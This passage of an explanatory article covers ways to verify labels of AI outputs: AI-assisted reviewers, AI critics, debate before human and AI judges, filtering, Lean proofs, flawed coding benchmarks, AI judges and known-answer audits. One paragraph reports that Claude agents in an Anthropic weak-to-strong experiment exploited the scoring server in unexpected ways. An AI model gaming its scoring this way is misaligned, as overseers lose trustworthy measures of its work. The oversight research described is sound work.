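|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request consistent with complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

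The seven figures average about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for the two together, so most of the improvement only brought students up to the assistant's level. Students using the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six requirements, but by small margins that Worledge and colleagues did not show to be statistically significant. These students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but also accepted some that unaided students tended to catch.

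Many of the errors the assistant prevented were wrongful rejections. For minor defects, the share of sound cases students accepted rose from 69% to 82%, while the share of defective cases they rejected rose only from 86% to 89%. The time limit may also have contributed to the gain, because students without help worked more slowly and the software marked any requirement they had not reached in time as satisfied.

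### When help improves accuracy

The two experiments used different tasks and people, but simple arithmetic shows why one verdict might help and another harm. Let x be the share of cases in which the helper supports the right conclusion. Let g be the reviewer's gain in accuracy in those cases and l the loss in the others. Then:

change in accuracy = xg − (1−x)l

In Irons and colleagues' experiment, replacing the full article with an explanation raised reviewers' accuracy by about 7 points when the AI's answer was right and lowered it by about 33 points when the answer was wrong. With 70% of answers right, overall accuracy falls by about 5 points. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, overall accuracy would be the same with explanations as with the full article when about 82% of the AI's answers were right (33/40). Reviewers with explanations would still approve more than twice as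 large a share of the wrong answers as reviewers with the article.

AI assistance therefore works only if the assistant makes fewer errors than the reviewer or its errors are easier to detect. The court assistant made fewer errors than the students. Jain and colleagues' assistant made more errors than the raters on the sentences where it was uncertain, but its quotations did little harm when its conclusion was wrong.

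A developer can't assume that a helper's errors will be easy to detect. The experts in *EduPanel* flagged only 44% of the errors planted in an AI judge's assessments. They could also revise their own ratings, and they changed 21% of those ratings after a faulty assessment and 17% after a correct one, so they often noticed a problem without changing their rating.

### AI critics

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques pointing out errors in code. To obtain known errors, OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated "flawless".

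CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. The researchers could adjust how much it reported by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised

A higher c favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

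More recent systems still miss many errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A reviewer who checks only the problems on a critic's list could miss such omissions too. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also accumulate when a developer combines several critics.

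### Debate before human judges

In a debate, the other side can reply to a false alarm that might go unanswered if it came from a lone critic. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether reading a debate between AIs helps people choose correctly. In five experiments, 507 people chose between true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. For example, they had to decide whether the US Army is working on 3D bioprinting to treat injured soldiers or on 3D printing to make more equipment. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. One copy argued for the true statement and the other for the false one, with three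 short turns each.

The comparison condition was consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer, whether or not it is correct, and the judge can question it.

| | Participants | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

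People in the debate group corrected nearly five wrong answers for every new mistake they made. Guessing again would have produced about 1.4 corrections per new mistake, because the group began below 50% accuracy. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than it may appear from the table, since a 9-point difference in final accuracy between groups this small could be chance.

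Combining judgements helped further. When Carro and colleagues sorted participants into groups of three and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no additional improvement.

Jain and colleagues tested a simpler form of debate, in which the AI made one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", with no replies. Fact-checkers were about as accurate with it as without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. The researchers suggest that the fact-checkers may have ignored the arguments. The fact-checkers could also search the web, so they depended less on what the AI told them.

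### Debate before AI judges

A developer may also want a weaker AI to judge the debate, since people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues showed the same kind of debate to several models, with these results:

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
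| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. In other tests, the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about the topic, and the effects of debate again varied. Those results are harder to interpret because the researchers told each model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to abandon that perspective if given strong enough reasons.

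*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion using only AI judges. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model read their arguments and decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

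The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, although one of those gains shrank to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. The critic made no significant difference in the other two pairings. In the three pairings that improved, false approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while wrongful rejections hardly changed.

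Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairings were those in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Among the correct verdicts the researchers examined from one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of those reached without a critic but only 16–31% of those reached with one. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only five pairings.

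Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed almost no verdicts. A developer collecting labels could therefore use a single independent critique instead of a full debate.

The two papers' findings on AI judges conflict less than their titles suggest, since both found that debate helped some judges and not others. Several differences in design probably account for the rest:

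- A judge can test a critic's counterexample by working through the program. No amount of reasoning will show what the US Army is researching, so a judge who doesn't know has to rely on how convincing each side sounds.
- Carro and colleagues always assigned one debater the false statement, so the existence of an objection revealed nothing. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the proposer, which made its disagreement informative.
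- Five of the six AI judges in the table already chose the right statement at least 84% of the time, which left debate less to add.
- Carro and colleagues mainly compared each judge's accuracy before and after a debate, while Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%, so by the second kind of comparison debate would not look harmful.

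### Filtering before review

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, used AI criticism to reduce the number of solutions that people have to read. Their method, OSVerify, aims to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting very few valid ones. It works in three steps:

1. A model splits a mathematical solution into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors in the whole and in each part.
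2. A second stage examines each proposed error 16 times, with the full solution in view, and records how often it judges the error serious enough to invalidate the solution.
3. If the highest of these rates reaches a set threshold, the system rejects the solution. Otherwise, a person reviews it.

The method relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. In one test, a model scored an AUC of 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging specific proposed errors.

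The baseline was voting, in which the model judges the whole solution 16 times and rejects it if the share of "reject" votes is high enough. Nie and colleagues set both methods to reject no more than 5% of valid solutions. On three sets of problems, OSVerify sent people 52%, 50% and 34% fewer invalid solutions than voting did, an average reduction of 46%. Further training of the second stage raised the average reduction to 57%.

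These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions on which they measured the result. A developer would have to set the threshold in advance, and the filter might then reject more than 5% of new valid solutions. Nie and colleagues also used the method, with stronger models, to check 11 mathematical papers from OpenAI. They found mistakes in every paper, and experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

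Filtering saves reviewers' time, but it does not necessarily make the answers they accept more reliable. On the hardest of the three problem sets, voting rejected about 36% of invalid solutions and OSVerify 58%. At those rates, in the earlier example where 20 of 1,000 candidates are right, a person would have to read about 647 candidates after voting or 431 after OSVerify. Either set would contain 19 right answers.

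In that example, only 16% of the answers the reviewer accepted were right. Filtering the answers with OSVerify first would raise this to 29% if the reviewer still accepted 10% of the wrong answers. But the remaining wrong answers would probably be harder to judge, because the filter would have removed those with errors an AI could find and confirm. If the reviewer accepted 25% of the remaining wrong answers, only 14% of the accepted answers would be right, slightly fewer than with no filter.

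## What can check or replace a reviewer's choice?

When AI assists a reviewer, a person still makes the final decision. For some tasks, a developer can instead get the label from a program that checks proofs, a set of software tests or the later course of a patient's illness. People still have to decide what the program should check, what the tests should cover and which outcome counts, but they do so in advance. A developer can therefore inspect those decisions once instead of relying on a new judgement for every label.

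### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code. A small core program checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so a persuasive style doesn't affect the result. The core has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through, but barring such bugs, a proof that passes does prove the statement as written.

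Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes what such a check can find in work that experts have long accepted. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026, the company announced that its staff and dozens of AI agents had rewritten the whole proof in Lean in 24 days, as 43.1 million lines of code.

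The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. Cook (2026) explains the most important one in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. A 1986 proof of a key theorem relied on an assertion that turned out to have counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom supplied a new proof, but anyone who had labelled the original proof "valid" in the intervening 40 years would have been wrong.

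People must still judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, the usual type for whole numbers includes 0, so a version that doesn't exclude 0 is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³). Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but no one can prove it.

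If a misstatement makes a theorem false, every attempt at a proof fails, which exposes the error. If it only makes the theorem too weak, a proof can still succeed and the error can go unnoticed. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* shows this with the claim that every prime above 2 is odd. A careless version adds the condition that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem applies to no number, and Lean accepts its proof.

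The same distinction applies to Axiom's result. The definitions behind its final statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, known as sporadic groups. The post calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A faulty definition that left one of these groups off the list would make the statement false and unprovable, but with a definition that was too broad, the statement could still be true and provable while claiming less than the real theorem.

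In *Paper2Lean* (2026), an AI system translated 20 research papers into Lean, and four specialists compared 494 formal statements with the originals. They found 473 (95.7%) faithful. Lean had accepted complete proofs of the other 21. If such errors occurred at random at this rate, about two-thirds of papers with 25 statements would contain at least one.

This comparison is also a reviewer's judgement and can be wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports a statement that most of the human reviewers had accepted as faithful to the original. A later check in Lean showed that the statement assumed a series would still converge if every term were made positive, which the original did not assume. For example, the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... converges, but it would not if every term were positive.

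A developer also has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one that matters. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with it did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

### Software tests

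Most programs have not been formally proven correct, so developers test them by running them on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. How convincing the code looks doesn't affect the result. But a test covers only the cases its author thought of, and it may require behavior the task didn't specify.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of AI coding ability. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug or feature request in a public software project. The model gets the description and the code but not the tests, which come from the change the project's programmers made to resolve the issue. OpenAI had three experts review every problem before releasing the set in 2024.

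In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of implementation, so they rejected solutions that worked. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
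- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set, and the true total could be higher because the audit left out the other 362.

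The other reason was contamination: models had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce an original fix or exact details of a description for at least some problems. Contamination makes the faulty tests more harmful, because a model that remembers the name "get_annotation" can pass a test that a model better at programming fails for not having seen the name.

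OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict. Others have tests that accept incomplete solutions, a fault that human reviewers found in 9.4% of all tasks and OpenAI's AI-assisted review found in 4.1%.

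In training, a test that is too strict wastes good solutions, while one that is too lenient rewards wrong ones, as the two easy tests did in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, uses a broader standard, whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. For the first version, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, worked with more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote down which faults would make them reject a change and which would only count against it. Cognition kept this standard in FrontierCode 2.0, which it launched in October 2026.

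Tests still check whether the code works, but an AI system can adapt them when a valid solution uses different names. The AI-written tests must fail on the original, faulty code, since a test that passes there has missed the fault. Language models assess qualities such as readability. Before a task goes into use, its author looks for wrong verdicts by trying to pass with a deliberately incomplete solution and to fail with a valid but unusual one.

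In one task, models had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines another way. The program behaved as required, so ordinary tests would have passed it, but the change failed because a later edit to the function could separate the lines.

FrontierCode therefore brings back human judgement, but uses it more carefully. A project's maintainers have authority, in Coyne's sense, over its style, so their preference is the standard there, but they can be mistaken like anyone else about whether a program works. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's rate of false approvals is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but they made FrontierCode themselves.

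### Later outcomes

Later events sometimes show whether an answer was right when no one could check it at the time. A biopsy may confirm a diagnosis, a borrower repays a loan or defaults, and a bridge stands or falls. These outcomes don't depend on how convincing the answer looked, but they arrive late. If a developer releases a new model every month and diagnoses take three months to confirm, each result is about a model three versions old, whose mistakes may differ from the current model's.

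Outcomes are also imperfect evidence about individual decisions. A patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis, or get worse after the best available treatment. Averaging over many patients reduces the effect of luck, but only if someone records the outcomes of similar patients under each option.

The selective labels problem, described earlier, also leaves some outcomes unknown. Suppose radiologists read scans from 1,000 patients and order biopsies for 120 of them, 80 of which find cancer. The biopsy records don't show how many of the other 880 patients have cancer.

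Random checks can fill this gap. If the hospital gives a later scan to a random quarter of the 880 patients and finds 5 cancers, each represents about 4 patients. That gives an estimate of 20 missed cancers, so the radiologists caught about 80 out of 100. In general, an item that had a probability π of being checked counts 1/π times. With only 5 cases the estimate is rough, and the method fails for any group that had no chance of being checked.

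Treatments are harder to compare, because no one can observe how a patient who received one drug would have done on another. Doctors may also give the second drug to sicker people, which would make it look worse than it is. A developer can assign the two options at random and compare the results if both are acceptable. If one is probably harmful, no one should run that experiment, so its outcomes stay unknown.

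### AI judges

Developers often have a language model label outputs in place of people, which is fast and cheap and works for tasks without tests or outcomes. The usual check is to compare the model's labels with human ones. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a yes-or-no decision. It works like this:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the AI judge labels them too.
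2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, they measure how well the AI's label matches the remaining people's labels, and how well the absent person's label does.
3. They calculate the share of items on which the AI matches at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person matches at least as well as the AI. Ties count for both.
4. A statistical test shows whether the AI's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of AI labels.
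5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for each person and correct for running several tests. If the AI wins against at least half of the people, it passes.

Suppose the AI and one person match the others equally well on 70 of 100 items, the AI does better on 12, and the person does better on 18. The AI then does at least as well as the person on 0.82 of the items, and the person does at least as well as the AI on 0.88. An allowance of 0.2 is subtracted from the person's share, so the AI has to beat 0.68, and it does so by a statistically significant margin. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 0.78, and 100 items are too few to establish that it does. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more. The same results could therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowdworker.

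Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten data sets. On nine of the data sets, at least one model passed with some form of instructions. In the main test, no model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot conversations, a task close to labelling preference pairs.

The procedure measures how closely a judge agrees with people, not with the ground truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels chosen from fixed categories, an ideal judge by this standard always gives the majority's answer. If three programmers all accept a faulty assertion, a judge that correctly rejects it loses every comparison on that item, because it matches neither of the remaining two programmers, whichever one the researcher sets aside.

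A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), drops the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's, and measures how much agreement changes. The AI passes if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%, with allowance for chance. Across 20 data sets and 18 models, AI judges passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% when each used its best instructions.

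One of these data sets, CIFAR-10H, has known labels, and people were right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and instructions were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people are nearly always right, but it doesn't show how well the test works on items that mislead most people.

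Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the AI limits every test that relies on human labels. They also advise against using their test when people agree only slightly more than chance, which was the case in most of their data sets of preferences between AI outputs. A judge can pass on such data because there is little agreement for it to reduce.

### Training on easier items

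Another approach still uses human labels, but only for items that people judge well, in the hope that the model will generalise to harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. In related work on weak-to-strong generalisation, they train a strong model on labels from a weaker model, which stands in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI made the second idea popular in 2023, when they found that strong models could do better than their weak teachers. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

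gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the 20-point gap. *Trust Functions* (2026), which reviews the later work, notes that students trained on a teacher's labels still do worse than students trained on correct labels, and that confident wrong labels can do severe damage when the new items differ from the training data.

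The AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that two of its researchers spent seven days on the problem with a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then raised this to 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production.

The agents could also send their attempts to a server for scoring, which requires known answers. Anthropic's technical report says that some agents exploited the scoring in ways the company had not expected, and that a general solution has yet to be found. The general solution is the part of the problem that matters to a developer who has no correct answers for hard items.

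Evidence on easy-to-hard generalisation has also become less favourable. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training on easy items did not consistently help with hard ones, and that training helped most when the training and test items were close in difficulty. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained on easier problems failed on harder ones. Models trained on hard problems also solved easy ones in the second paper, but did so inconsistently in the first.

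A developer can still label easy items first and gradually move to harder ones, but needs some correct answers at each level of difficulty to know whether what the model learned from easier items also works there.

### Auditing reviewers with a known-answer set

Every approach so far works better with a known-answer set, which also lets a developer test the selection assumption in a particular project before training on the labels.

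The audit should use a random sample of the outputs that reviewers see, not outputs with planted errors. The developer then establishes the ground truth for each item with a stronger method than the reviewers used, such as a proof checker, thorough tests, a later outcome or a panel of experts with far more time. Whoever establishes the ground truth should not see the reviewers' verdicts. Reviewers should not know which items are in the audit, because they may check those more carefully.

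Suppose reviewers accept or reject 10,000 outputs, and the developer checks a random 200. The reviewers were wrong on 20 of them, or 10%. The approximate 95% margin of error for a share p among n items is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.1 and n = 200, the margin is 0.042, or about 4 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably between 6% and 14%. Halving the margin would take four times as many checks. The formula doesn't work when the checks find no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. A common rule in that case is to use 3/n as the upper limit, which is 1.5% for 200 items.

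The overall error rate can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 16 of the 20 mistakes were false approvals, out of 160 approved outputs in the sample. Easy tasks accounted for 120 of the approvals, of which 4 were false (3.3%), and hard tasks accounted for 40, of which 12 were false (30%). If hard tasks later make up half of the approved outputs instead of a quarter, the share of approvals that are false will rise from 10% to about 17%, even if reviewers judge each kind of task as well as before.

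With only 40 hard items, the margin of error on the 30% estimate is about 14 points, so the developer should check more hard items. The developer also needs to define "hard" by something known for every item, such as task length. A definition based on whether reviewers made a mistake couldn't be applied to items nobody checked.

For preference pairs, the audit needs mixed pairs and a separate figure for each important kind of question. If reviewers pick the right answer 75% of the time overall but only 40% of the time on drug doses, a developer shouldn't train on their choices about doses.

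### Correcting the average

The audit can also correct figures based on the unchecked labels. In 2023, the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this, called prediction-powered inference. It combines many cheap labels with a few correct ones. For an average, the formula is:

estimate = (average cheap label over all items) + (average of truth − cheap label over the checked items)

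In the example, an output scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Reviewers approved 7,800 of the 10,000 outputs, so the first average is 0.78. Among the 200 checked outputs, they wrongly approved 16 and wrongly rejected 4. The correction is (4 − 16)/200, or −0.06, and adding it to the first average gives an estimate of 0.72. The developer should report that about 72% of the outputs are right.

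The developer could also ignore the reviewers and use the 200 checked items alone. In that sample, 148 outputs were right, or 74%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Prediction-powered inference narrows the margin to about 4.4 points, which would take almost 400 checks without the reviewers' labels. The margin is narrower because the method also uses the 9,800 unchecked labels, which are right often enough to be informative. If the reviewers had been guessing, the corrected estimate would still be right on average, but its margin could be wider than the one from the 200 checks alone.

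The cheap labels can also come from an AI judge, even if no one has shown that it judges as people do. But if the "truth" in the formula is itself a set of human labels, the correction gives what those people would have said on average, including any errors they share.

The method corrects only the average, so a developer who learns that 10% of approvals are false still doesn't know which ones. A separate estimate for each kind of task can at least show where reviewers' labels are good enough to train on and where the money would be better spent on more checks.
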